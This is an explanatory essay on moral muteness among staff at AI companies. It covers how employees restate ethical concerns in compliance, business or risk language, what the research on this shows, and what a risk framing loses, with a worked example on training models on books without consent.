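# Moral muteness at AI companies: how ethical worries are restated as risks, and which ones get acted on

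## What moral muteness is

Moral muteness is the habit of avoiding moral language at work, even when one's reasons are moral. The term comes from research on business managers in the 1980s. It covers people who keep quiet about a practice they think is wrong, and people who object but present the objection as a question of law, engineering or money.

Suppose an employee at an AI company comes to believe that the company's chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. She could put this to her manager in at least four ways:

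- In moral language: "We are taking advantage of lonely people, and we ought to stop."
- In compliance language: "This may breach consumer protection law and our own policy on vulnerable users."
- In the language of reliability: "In long conversations the model stops following its instruction to encourage outside friendships."
- In business language: "If a newspaper gets hold of this, we will lose subscribers."

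She may have the same motive each time, but her manager could reasonably respond to each sentence differently. Retraining the model would deal with the reliability complaint. A good press office might deal with the business complaint without changing anything for the users.

Moral language means words that call something right, wrong, unfair, a duty or a violation of someone's rights. Compliance language is about whether conduct follows a rule, reliability language is about whether a product meets its specification, and business language is about revenue, reputation and legal cost. AI companies also often use risk language, which describes a concern as a possible harm with a likelihood, a severity and a mitigation (a step that makes the harm rarer or milder). The employee might write "emotional dependence: moderate severity, likely among heavy users, mitigated by break reminders". Translation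 means restating a moral concern in compliance, reliability, business or risk language.

People are morally mute only if they hold a moral conviction and keep it out of what they say. A safety researcher who sincerely thinks about a dangerous model in terms of probabilities and deaths is not mute when she talks about risk, because she is saying what she thinks.

### Bird and Waters on managers

The term "moral muteness" comes from *The Moral Muteness of Managers* (1989), by Frederick Bird, a scholar of comparative ethics, and James Waters, a management scholar. They described managers who followed moral standards but talked as though only practicality and the organization's interests guided them.

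*The Nature of Managerial Moral Standards* (1987), the pair's earlier interview study, shows the same pattern in detail. They asked managers about moral issues in their daily work because, if asked directly about their principles, managers might offer idealized views or reply that principles seldom came up. They then coded each case for the standards the manager seemed to be applying, and found seven across 193 cases. Managers appealed to fair treatment in 30.1% of cases, fair competition in 29.5%, honesty in communication in 25.9%, responsibility to the organization in 21.2%, special consideration for particular people in 15.0%, respect for law in 9.3%, and corporate social responsibility in 5.7%.

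These managers held largely the same moral views but did not seem to share them with each other. *The Moral Dimension of Organizational Culture* (Waters and Bird, 1987) describes morality as "a live topic" for individual managers but close to "a non-topic" among groups of them. Waters and Bird very seldom got the sense that managers discussed moral questions the way they discussed marketing or finance, though this was an impression from interviews rather than a count of conversations. They also conceded that their method probably drew out too many stories in which the speaker behaved well. Even so, almost half the cases involved conduct that the managers themselves judged immoral, ambiguous or uncertain.

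According to the 1989 article, managers avoided moral talk because they saw it as a threat to harmony in the organization, to their effectiveness as managers, and to their own image of power. Minette Drumwright, who later ran an interview study of advertising staff with Patrick Murphy, describes more specific worries in *Moral Muteness*, a teaching video from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas. Some interviewees feared that raising ethics would make them seem to lack business sense, and one reported being told to "go run a church". Others did not want to cause trouble, or wanted colleagues to see them as team players.

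Bird and Waters also listed four long-term costs:

- Moral amnesia, in which people lose sight of the ethical side of business practice.
- Moral stress on individual managers.
- Neglect of moral abuses.
- Weaker authority for ethical standards.

The 1987 interviews help explain the second and fourth of these. Managers faced competing demands, such as treating everyone impartially and making allowances for a long-serving employee, and had to settle them alone. Waters and Bird argued that a standard becomes binding on people largely because they have openly agreed to it with colleagues. If nobody discusses the standard, each manager holds it as a private opinion, which is easier to abandon under commercial pressure.

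The managers interviewed frequently described the moral choice as one that had cost or would cost their firm money, such as ending unjustified price differences between customers or improving working conditions. People who want to avoid moral talk can sometimes make a business case instead, arguing that doing the right thing is also profitable. But many of the concerns these managers had in mind had no business case, at least in the short run.

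### How general the habit is

Bird and Waters studied how managers talk. Mayer (2016) pointed out in a conference talk, *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, that employees also tend to leave morality out when they try to influence management.

The people who care most about a cause may do the most to strip it of moral content. *Corporate greening as amoralization* (Crane, 2000) treats environmental policy in companies as a case of issue selling, in which an employee tries to get managers to give a problem attention and resources. Environmental champions themselves removed some of the moral content through the way they presented the issue and managed the impression they made. In conventional companies, staff preferred to talk about science, cost and customer satisfaction, and regarded moral talk as emotive. In companies that put a social mission ahead of profit, senior managers spoke at length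 about their own values but were reluctant to bring that language to other levels of the organization. Several AI companies say their mission is to benefit humanity, but a stated mission does not guarantee that people use moral language in meetings.

Moral muteness can vary by country. For *The moral muteness of managers: An Anglo-American phenomenon?*, Molthan-Hill interviewed 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy between 2002 and 2004, and asked both groups the same questions. The British managers stressed their moral neutrality. The Germans tended to use moral arguments about the environment, and often gave them more weight than financial ones. The sample is small, with only one manager from most of the companies, and the interviews record what managers told a researcher rather than what they said to their bosses. Still, the difference suggests that managers learn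 from the people around them which arguments sound professional.

Robert Jackall, a sociologist, described some of that learning in *Moral Mazes* (1988), a study of managers in American corporations. Bosses there push details down the hierarchy, which spares them what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge". A boss asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then replies that he can surely do better. This goes on until the subordinate works out the solution the boss wanted from the start, without the boss having to know exactly what harm it involves. The subordinate learns which answers the boss will accept, even though nobody has forbidden him to mention the harm.

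### Silence, deafness and blindness

Bird later widened the subject in *The Muted Conscience* (1996), which covers the failings of moral silence, deafness and blindness. Silence is the plainest kind of muteness, in which a person notices a moral issue and says nothing. A morally deaf person does not take in the moral concerns that other people raise, and a morally blind person does not notice the moral issue at all.

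Moral muteness also includes several ways of speaking. *Moral Muteness*, a reference entry by Bird (reposted in 2025), distinguishes four forms. People fail to speak out about wrongs they witness. They hold back ideals they would like to see put into practice, or give them up too quickly in bargaining. They water down criticism of colleagues' work. They also disguise moral concerns as economic calculation or office politics, which is the form closest to translation. Bird calls mute people deceptive, like hypocrites, except that they conceal convictions they have instead of claiming ones they lack.

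He also treats muteness as a matter of degree, citing the example of a braking system for US Air Force planes. Several engineers at the manufacturer quietly warned their superiors that the four-disk brake would not stop the aircraft safely. The superiors went ahead with test flights, partly to keep to the schedule, and the planes failed to stop within the expected distance. The engineers then altered the test report to allow for longer stopping distances, submitted it unsigned, and did nothing more to raise the alarm. The Air Force discovered the fault as soon as it tested the brakes, and the company had to redesign them at much greater expense.

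The failure of the engineers' warning is hard to explain by wording alone. They raised a technical safety problem at a company that makes technical products, and heeding it was in the company's financial interest. How hard someone presses a concern, and whether their superiors are willing to listen, can matter more than how they word it.

Deafness has its own causes. According to *Sounds of Silence*, an article on why employees withhold bad news, top managers often feel threatened by negative feedback and may dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever brought it. They also find criticism from subordinates less accurate and less legitimate than criticism from above.

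Bird attributes muteness partly to an inflated idea of what morality requires. People who learn that their firm is paying bribes tend to see two options, going public at the risk of their jobs or keeping quiet, and they overlook smaller steps such as asking questions or finding allies. He adds that moral talk can itself produce muteness when executives use it mainly to praise themselves and blame others. Ethics then begins to seem like a subject for saints and sinners, and people with an ordinary doubt about an ordinary decision avoid the subject.

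Scholars disagree on whether translating moral concerns into other terms contributes to moral muteness or helps remedy it. Bird's book recommends simple moral words such as "ought" and "should". Drumwright advises people to present themselves as protecting the organization and to point out the potential consequences for it, in the same video that defines muteness as including speech that obscures moral beliefs. An employee who followed her advice closely could end up doing something very like Bird's fourth form.

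### A worry's path through an AI company

At a large AI company, several groups handle ethical worries. Responsible AI staff look for and try to reduce social and ethical harms from the company's products, such as discrimination or damage to users' wellbeing. Safety researchers test what models can do and work on keeping them under control. Lawyers assess the company's exposure to lawsuits and regulatory action. Compliance staff check conduct against law and internal policy, and may run reporting channels, such as hotlines, where staff can formally raise concerns. Communications staff manage what the public hears. Product managers and executives usually make the final decision. Companies divide this work differently, and at a small one the same person may do several of these jobs.

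A worry has to go through five steps before it changes anything. Someone notices a problem, puts it into words and sends it somewhere. Other people weigh it against everything else that needs time and money, and somebody decides. Blindness stops a worry at the first step, muteness at the second or third, and deafness at the fourth. A worry can also reach the decision-maker intact and be rejected because they disagree with it.

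The second and third steps affect each other. Lawyers look for legal exposure and safety researchers look for dangerous capabilities, so an employee who chooses whom to tell has already partly chosen how to word the concern. The channel matters too. Bird complains that anonymous hotlines mostly invite accusations of rule-breaking and leave little room for tentative questions about whether a practice is right.

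Not every worry translates equally well, and four examples show the range.

- A model could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon. Here the moral and risk wordings nearly coincide, since the wrong consists almost entirely in the possible deaths.
- A chatbot could make lonely users dependent. Researchers can try to measure that harm, but it builds up slowly, and the same behaviour may show up in the company's figures as healthy engagement.
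- A company could train a model on people's work without their consent. Many who object to this think it wrongs the writers and artists even if none of them loses any income, and a form with boxes for likelihood and severity has no obvious place for that.
- A company could sell a well-functioning model for surveillance. Reliability language is no help to the objector, because the model is doing what the customer bought it to do, and a more accurate model might make things worse.

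### How to study something people do not say

Silence leaves little trace, so researchers have to get at it indirectly, and each method has a characteristic weakness.

Interviews, the method behind most of the work above, depend on people remembering and admitting what they held back. Questionnaires reach more people. In one questionnaire, which *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* used in Swedish translation, people report how often they spoke up about problems at work and how often they stayed silent. Those who stayed silent then rate possible reasons, such as the belief that nothing would have changed, fear of the consequences, or a wish not to embarrass others. But the opening question groups together conduct that is "wrong, inefficient, immoral, or otherwise problematic", so the questionnaire cannot detect when someone reported an immoral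 practice as an inefficient one.

Large employee surveys mostly measure fear of speaking up. In a global survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2024), a research organization, 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm in reporting misconduct, and 24% did not trust that their report would stay confidential. These figures help explain silence but don't measure how many people kept silent. Surveys on this subject may also miss the people they are about. *See Something Say Something* reports a low response rate to its anonymous survey of finance professionals about voicing ethical concerns.

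Translation is even harder to detect, because a risk memo reads the same whether or not its writer had a moral objection. To show translation, a researcher needs both the private view and the public wording. Experiments can collect both, as Sonenshein (2006) did in *Crafting social issues at work*. For real decisions the evidence is patchier and comes from company policies, internal messages revealed by leaks or lawsuits, and the accounts of people who resigned. Those people often describe the moral concern that the public wording left out, but they wrote after the event and had usually lost the argument.

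## How AI staff word their concerns

People play down their moral reasons at work even when the company is imaginary and they have no job to lose, as Sonenshein showed in his 2006 experiment with MBA students. *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007) describes the method. Each student chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. Half read about a company that embraces social responsibility, and half about a company that shuns it. Each student then wrote a memo urging a boss, a peer or a subordinate at the company to take up the issue.

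Compared with the private statements, the memos gave more economic reasons, such as the issue's importance to the company's financial success. They gave fewer reasons based on values, such as the idea that everyone deserves fair treatment. Both differences were larger when students wrote to a boss or to the company that shunned social responsibility.

Some of this gap may come from the task itself, since people in any setting would probably give different reasons when explaining why they care about something than when trying to persuade a colleague. But every student had to persuade somebody, and those writing to a boss still held back more of their moral reasons. The reader's rank and the company's values therefore also seem to matter.

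Sonenshein distinguishes between embellishing an issue, by adding economic reasons, and subtracting parts of it. Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* gives the example of a human resources manager who wants a more diverse workforce to redress past discrimination. When she speaks to her superiors, she argues instead that diverse staff would bring in new customers and raise sales. She is morally mute because she dropped the moral argument, which her superiors would still have heard if she had only added the one about sales.

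Sonenshein mostly approves of this. He told Conner that fitting an argument to its audience is an important skill, and that he admires people who try to sell social change inside businesses. He also saw drawbacks, since an organization may not know the real reasons for its own actions, and employees may feel anxious about saying one thing while believing another. Economic language may not be the most persuasive, either. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, reports later work by Mayer, Sonenshein and others that favours moral arguments tied to the company's mission.

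### What responsible AI staff report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments. Most of the evidence is therefore what staff told researchers about their own tactics, with no record of the meetings where they used them.

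Many of those staff say they deliberately translate their concerns into arguments that leadership already accepts. They have an incentive to do this. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and leadership frequently resists the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Making a business case is one of AI staff's main tactics. They tell leadership that responsible AI will keep customers' trust, protect the brand and reduce the risk of legal trouble. Participants in two of the studies said that work on explaining models' outputs gained support once colleagues saw that particular customers wanted it.

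Staff also appeal to regulatory risk. An employee can present a bias test as something the company needs before it can operate in a regulated market, which makes it sound less optional than an ethical request. Deng and colleagues think this works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, which already give legal exposure attention and money. Staff have used the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, as a reason to invest even before it was in force.

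Law may also influence which worries people take seriously. Privacy consistently came first in four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and Deng and colleagues connect this to existing privacy regulation. Fairness and transparency ranked high in two of the surveys and low in the other two. These rankings don't measure how people word their concerns, but an employee with a privacy worry can usually cite a statute, while one who thinks the company is exploiting lonely users may have nothing as definite to cite.

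Deng and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on profit-driven arguments. Practitioners in many of the studies thought these arguments tended to produce surface-level compliance rather than real ethical change. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. The incentives make this plausible, since a manager who agrees to a bias test because a scandal would be expensive has little reason to continue once a scandal looks unlikely.

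However, the warning rests largely on practitioners' impressions. Surface compliance fell short of what they wanted, but in a company that puts launches first, the realistic alternative may have been no test at all. Interviews can't settle this, because nobody saw how the same manager would have responded to a moral argument.

### Choosing words that colleagues accept

Some AI practitioners have worded ethical concerns as a risk of bad press. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations in late 2019. Many said that colleagues could treat responsible AI as a "taboo topic". Their organizations mostly acted under outside pressure, especially from catastrophic media coverage. Some practitioners used that pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out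 about a practice.

The ProPublica question restates a moral worry without using moral words, but it only works if the people in the meeting already suspect that the practice would look bad to outsiders. Everyone can then act on the moral judgment without having to state it.

A PhD student given the pseudonym Kate, who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, told interviewers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) that she "very rarely" used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because she considered them loaded. Instead, she learned each team's jargon and told its members that she was there to help them make a better product, since everybody could support that.

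Kate's approach suits a model that works badly for some users, but it is less useful when the product shouldn't exist. Several of the study's 25 interviewees described an ethical problem whose solution was to leave AI out of the feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the AI.

Translating an ethical concern into a business case can also raise the standard of proof. Another interviewee, James, had interned at a large technology company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence linking the platform to real-world harm. It had to be concrete enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by adding friction to it. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there. An employee worried about lonely chatbot users could face the same problem. Once she makes a business case, her colleagues can reasonably ask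 her to prove it, and the company's revenue figures may contradict it.

Quantifying fairness causes a related difficulty. Ethics workers sometimes recommended fairness toolkits, software that compares how well a model performs for different groups of people. Engineers then asked what score they had to reach, and whether 80% or 85% would be enough. Often no law or agreed standard set one, so the team still had to decide what it owed the people affected. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that ethics practices built on quantification gain legitimacy at the expense of people's lived experience. A user's account of being harmed can count for less than a metric, even if the metric doesn't measure that harm.

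Not all of this rewording is moral muteness. An engineer who hears only that a model is unfair doesn't know what to change, so somebody has to turn the complaint into a technical task. Deng and colleagues found that staff with backgrounds in law, ethics or design often struggle to do this. People also describe their work in the language of their profession. In interviews by Rakova and colleagues, project managers talked about product life cycles and industry trends, while lawyers talked about governance guidelines. Both groups may just have been saying what they thought.

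Some staff treat ethical concerns as reputational risks because their job requires it, whatever they privately believe. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees technology companies put in charge of ethics. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* summarizes their argument that this work conflicts with three beliefs common in the industry: that technology can solve social problems, that the industry rewards merit, and that markets should decide. Deng and colleagues report that the study also found organizations telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful bias.

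Deng and colleagues report that companies have moved towards dedicated responsible AI roles and routine fairness tests since the earlier interviews, most clearly from 2023 onwards. Some companies now count good documentation of a model's behaviour towards employees' performance targets. Staff there probably have less need to avoid the word "fairness" than Kate did. But the word may be easier to say partly because it now refers to a test, and an employee who uses it more broadly still has to explain what she means.

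### Fear, and who is in the room

Responsible AI staff also hold back to protect themselves. Madaio and colleagues (2020), who studied AI fairness checklists, found that some workers feared that pushing fairness issues would hurt their careers, or expected colleagues to label them troublemakers. One interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* called it risky to be "very loud" about slowing a product down. Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

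Interviews of this kind probably miss many of the most cautious people. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reports 25 interviews from more than 150 professionals approached, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 conversations and took notes during the rest, which limits what their study can show about exact wording.

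*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) compares how people discuss ethics in a game and at work. The researchers recruited 16 people from four existing teams. Three of the teams came from two companies, and the fourth came from an activist group that campaigns against policing and prison technology. Each team played *What Could Go Wrong?*, a game in which players match an AI application, such as autonomous food delivery, with a kind of user, such as a blind user, or an event, such as random crashes, and discuss the possible harms. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the players about how the game differed from ethics discussions at work.

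One participant said she discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group, but discussed AI replacing workers with only some of its members. Another talked about worker exploitation during the game and said she wouldn't feel comfortable raising it if managers were in the room. Each voices a concern to some people but not others, which is closer to direct evidence of muteness than a general remark about tactics. However, the researchers heard only the game and relied on participants' accounts of what happened at work.

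These participants mostly kept quiet about such concerns rather than restating them in other terms. Nobody forbade criticism in either of the following examples. A woman whose colleagues had called her "too negative at work" said she was trying to save her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another participant found it hard to object in large company meetings where people greeted new technology with a stream of approving emojis.

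Employees don't always hold back in front of a manager. One of the corporate teams played with its manager, and a member said she didn't think people filtered what they said. That team's job was to evaluate the ethics of its company's products, so its members had more practice at objecting and a clearer right to do so. The activists adjusted to their audience too. One said she would have joked around more if the other players had been less critical. Employees also have to think about who decides their pay.

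### What counts as in scope

The corporate teams often limited discussion by calling a concern out of scope. This is a gentle way to turn someone down, because nobody has to say the concern is mistaken, only that the group can't or won't deal with it. Participants in *Power and Play* put climate damage and gradual cultural change in this category. One recalled a colleague bringing up the climate impact of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a large team discussion. The point fell "on deaf ears" because the team had been told to use the models.

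Ordinary features of the work narrowed the scope of discussion. Time was short, so engineers could dismiss an unlikely harm as an edge case. Teams had to recommend fixes, so they quickly turned to what a technical change could achieve. Harms that nobody could measure were harder to address. Companies also assigned ethics to specialists, which allowed other staff to regard it as somebody else's job.

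Internal forms had a similar effect. One participant said her company's tools included focused questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, but put less emphasis on the platform's effects on society. Madaio and colleagues found, in partial conflict with this, that a checklist could help individual employees by making it legitimate to raise the issues on it. Both can be true, because a form that prompts workers to raise demographic bias and gives them some official backing may also make it harder than before to raise concerns that aren't on the form.

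When an ethical worry is serious enough, staff may stop classing it as ethics. A participant at a media streaming company said that certain ethical problems threatened the product so badly that they became "product" questions. These problems then presumably reach people with more authority. If this happens regularly, it also hurts the reputation of ethics inside the company, because only the problems that nobody considers urgent are still called ethical.

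The limits differ between companies. Staff at the same streaming company did discuss how generative models affect artists, which is close to the worry about training on people's work without consent. They raised it in relation to specific products, and a company that depends on artists has business reasons to care.

### What became of engineers' concerns

Ethical worries are common outside responsible AI teams. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which more than half of 421 software developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This suggests that many had concerns they could have raised, whether or not they did.

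Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on and, if so, what they did. They left ethics undefined so that respondents wouldn't limit themselves to official topics such as fairness. Of 115 respondents, 17 described concerns about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. The respondents volunteered, and many didn't work on AI, so these figures can't show how common each worry is among AI staff.

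The follow-up interviews with 21 of the engineers show how they argued and what happened next.

| Concern | How the engineer argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A possible error in crane safety simulations | Reported it as a fault | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| An app tracking workers' locations on their own phones | Raised privacy and proposed switching tracking off outside the work site | The manager sympathized but rejected the fix as too much work |
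| Research on identifying people from their faces | Said the team lacked the resources | The project moved to an easier task, checking whether two pictures show the same person |
| Weak vetting of employers in a job-matching app | Quoted the organization's code of ethics | The engineer later described a director's warning that a career in the sector was "pretty much over" |
| A rushed update to hospital software | Refused, saying it put patients' lives at risk for money | Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary |
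| A company whose business was payday lending | Considered it pointless to object | The business continued |

The facial recognition case is a clear example of translation in AI work. The researcher told management he was worried about bias and surveillance, but tied these concerns to the team's shortage of staff. In Sonenshein's terms, he embellished the issue, and by his own account it worked. Another interviewee said that "ethics wins" at work were really marketing wins, which happened when the incentives lined up.

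But plain moral language worked in the hospital case. The engineer told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives for "a pile of money". He may have succeeded because he threatened to refuse, or because patient safety already matters in a hospital, and we can't tell from one case how much his wording helped. The location-tracking engineer had a sympathetic manager and a practical technical proposal, but still failed to get the fix made because it took too much work.

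Across the interviews, the researchers found that the breadth of a concern affected how likely it was to be resolved. They ranked concerns from narrow to broad: bugs, deliberate features, whole products, and the organization's reason for existing. Technical fixes worked best for bugs and features. Concerns that challenged established goals were harder to resolve, however the engineer approached them. The engineer at the payday lender said that objecting would have meant asking the founders to close the company, which was "not really a concern you can raise".

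He kept silent because he thought speaking up would achieve nothing, not out of fear or tact, so better wording wouldn't have helped him much. An employee at an AI company who objects to building more powerful models at all would face the same problem. But a colleague who objects to one unsafe release is asking for something the company can do without giving up its business.

### Staff at frontier labs

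Most of this evidence comes from people unlike the safety researchers at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues call for more study of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Their review covers work up to August 2025, most of it on predictive or traditional machine learning. The participants were often machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists or researchers who study users. Lawyers and executives appeared less often, although they help decide what happens to a concern. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, which matters because managers' willingness to use moral arguments seems to vary between countries.

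Frontier safety researchers may restate their ethical worries as risks less often, at least on their main subject, because risk language already fits a worry about mass-casualty weapons. A researcher who tests models for that danger might still have to reword her concern if she thought the company was wronging the authors whose books it trained on.

Public documents give some idea of the vocabulary that surrounds AI staff. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical". In 2024, when mentions of ethics, safety and risk all peaked, the articles mentioned ethics seven times, "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The article that mentioned ethics most was about a new chief compliance officer, and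 used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of those used an ethics word in the text.

Wilfley and colleagues take this as evidence of ethics-washing, the use of ethical talk to improve a company's reputation without accepting real constraints, but the word counts don't establish that. "Safety" can name a moral concern, and a company that rarely mentions ethics is not obviously using ethics to improve its image. The counts do show which words OpenAI prefers in public, and a new employee could easily learn from that public usage which words sound normal. They may not reflect how staff speak in private meetings, since company articles are written for outsiders.

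Ethics words appeared in 17.2% of the 180 research publications that Wilfley and colleagues checked, more than four times the rate in the web articles. The audience mattered here too, because academic readers expect some discussion of ethics. Two of the three publications that used ethics words most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, who may have insisted on such discussion.

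## What is kept and what is lost when a wrong is restated as a risk

In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Risk analysts usually mean something narrower, an expected loss. They multiply the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and add up the results:

expected loss = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome and s is its severity, in deaths, dollars or some other unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this use of "risk" to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. If a reactor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill ten people, the expected loss is 0.01 deaths. Analysts can then compare that figure with the one for fossil fuels, an example that *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* also uses. A company form may have boxes for "low" and "high" instead of numbers,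 but whoever fills it in must still judge probability and severity.

The formula suits injuries, deaths and financial losses, because people can count them and mostly agree that they are bad. It works less well when the objection is about how someone treated other people.

### What the formula leaves out

Two acts can carry the same expected loss and still differ morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at a person from a high building with throwing one off without checking whether anyone is below. The first act is an attempt to hurt somebody and the second is reckless, but that difference doesn't show up in a probability. Neither does consent. A climber on a dangerous route and a villager below a badly built dam might face the same chance of death, but only the villager has a complaint against anyone.

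The formula leaves out fairness between people because it adds everyone's losses together. Suppose the only options are to expose one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected loss is 0.9 deaths in the first case and 1 in the second, so anyone who follows the formula must choose the first. Many people would rather spread the danger than put it all on one person.

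Some wrongs cause no loss. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong, which is unjust treatment. In the paper's example, a company's hiring algorithm rejects a job seeker for belonging to a legally protected group, but the job seeker never wanted to work there and gladly accepts a job elsewhere. The company has wronged the applicant without harming them, so an analyst who adds up losses would record none.

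The distinction also affects what the company has to do next. Diberardino and colleagues argue that people who call a wrong a harm may understate the duty to put it right, since someone can suffer a harm without anybody owing them a remedy. When "we owe these users an apology" is restated as "moderate severity, likely", readers can no longer tell who has to act.

Complicity is also hard to restate as a risk. Many people think it matters whether they took part in a wrong, even one that would have happened without them. But if a rival would have sold the same customer an equally good model, a company's refusal to sell barely changes the expected loss, so under the formula the company has almost no reason to refuse.

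The missing wrongs can be listed as further outcomes. A completed harms-modeling form from Microsoft does this, rating dignity loss "moderate", liberty loss "low" and privacy loss "high". *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) goes further and defines an ethical risk as one that may cause people involved with an AI system to fail in their responsibilities to each other. Both approaches include the wrong, but somebody still has to answer the original moral question of how bad a loss of dignity is.

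In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) object to rating violations of rights on a scale from trivial to serious. Such a scale suggests that a company may violate a right a little, whereas they regard fundamental rights as limits that others may cross only in narrowly defined circumstances. In their example, a system can pass a fairness test that has a permitted error rate even though some people may still suffer discrimination.

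### The four worries as risks

The worry about a mass-casualty weapon loses the least when it is restated as a risk. Suppose safety staff assume a one-in-10,000 chance that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is ten deaths, which they can weigh against the cost of a safeguard. Something is still lost, because this calculation treats the possible massacre as exactly as bad as ten certain deaths. Many people would go to greater lengths to prevent the massacre, and anyone who strictly follows the calculation has to call that a mistake.

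An average can hide harm to lonely chatbot users. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) points out that risk analysts look at whole populations and may dismiss even immense harm to individuals when the collective benefit is large. If 990,000 users each gain one point on a wellbeing scale from talking to a chatbot, and 10,000 lonely users each lose 50 points, the total still rises by 490,000 points. An employee could ask for separate figures for heavy users, which would make their losses visible, but she would still have no way to record her view that the company is taking advantage of them.

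In the surveillance case, a more accurate face recognition model lowers the measured risk, because the police who bought it will wrongly stop fewer people. But they can also follow the people they are looking for more reliably, which is what the objector was worried about. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) quotes Emanuel Moss, a researcher who studied "ethics owners", as saying more generally that many of technology's most intractable social effects come from products that "work exactly as intended". An analyst could try to estimate how many people will stay away from protests because of the cameras, but that is much harder to count than false matches.

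Training on people's work without consent loses the most in translation, as a worked example shows.

### A worked example

Suppose an employee objects that her company trained a model on books without asking the authors. Her manager asks how big the risk is. She first looks for measurable harm to the authors, and if nobody can show that the model has reduced their sales, she finds almost none.

She then restates the worry as legal exposure. She sets the possible loss at $1.5 billion, the amount of Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers over pirated books. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She assumes that her own company has a 5% chance of losing that much and that a $20 million fix would remove the danger completely. Later, a court rules in favour of another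 AI company, and she lowers the chance to 1%.

| How she states the worry | Assumed chance | Size of loss | Expected loss | Worth a $20 million fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm to authors | Any | Near zero (assumed) | Near zero | No |
| Legal exposure before the ruling | 5% | $1.5 billion | $75 million | Yes |
| Legal exposure after the ruling | 1% | $1.5 billion | $15 million | No |

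Only the settlement size is a real figure. With these figures, the fix isn't worthwhile if the chance of the loss is below about 1.3%. The authors are in the same position in all three rows because nobody has consulted them.

Wording also affects which remedy looks adequate. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) recounts that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, then became "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". In 2024 the company hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source of books. He wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and his team instead bought millions of print books to scan.

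The judge found that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Buying the books, even second-hand, therefore dealt with a large part of the legal problem. It gave no more say to an author who objected to AI training itself. That would have required asking for permission, and Anthropic copied both the bought and the pirated books without the plaintiffs' authorization.

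Legal exposure still led to a settlement for authors, which an estimate of lost sales might not have done. The settlement is worth about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, although Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against it. Legal risk is connected to consent because copyright exists partly to make people ask before they copy. But legal risk depends on what courts will enforce. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal set no precedent, so what courts will enforce against other companies remains uncertain.

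### Power and Kaminski on the costs of risk thinking

The lawsuit in this example is what Michael Power, an accounting professor, calls a secondary risk. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) distinguishes the primary risks that organizations such as insurers and professional firms are supposed to handle for others from secondary risks to their own reputation and finances. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor is blamed. Power argued that organizations were spending increasing effort on secondary risks. Almost anything can damage a reputation, so managers who set out to protect one end up treating everything as a risk.

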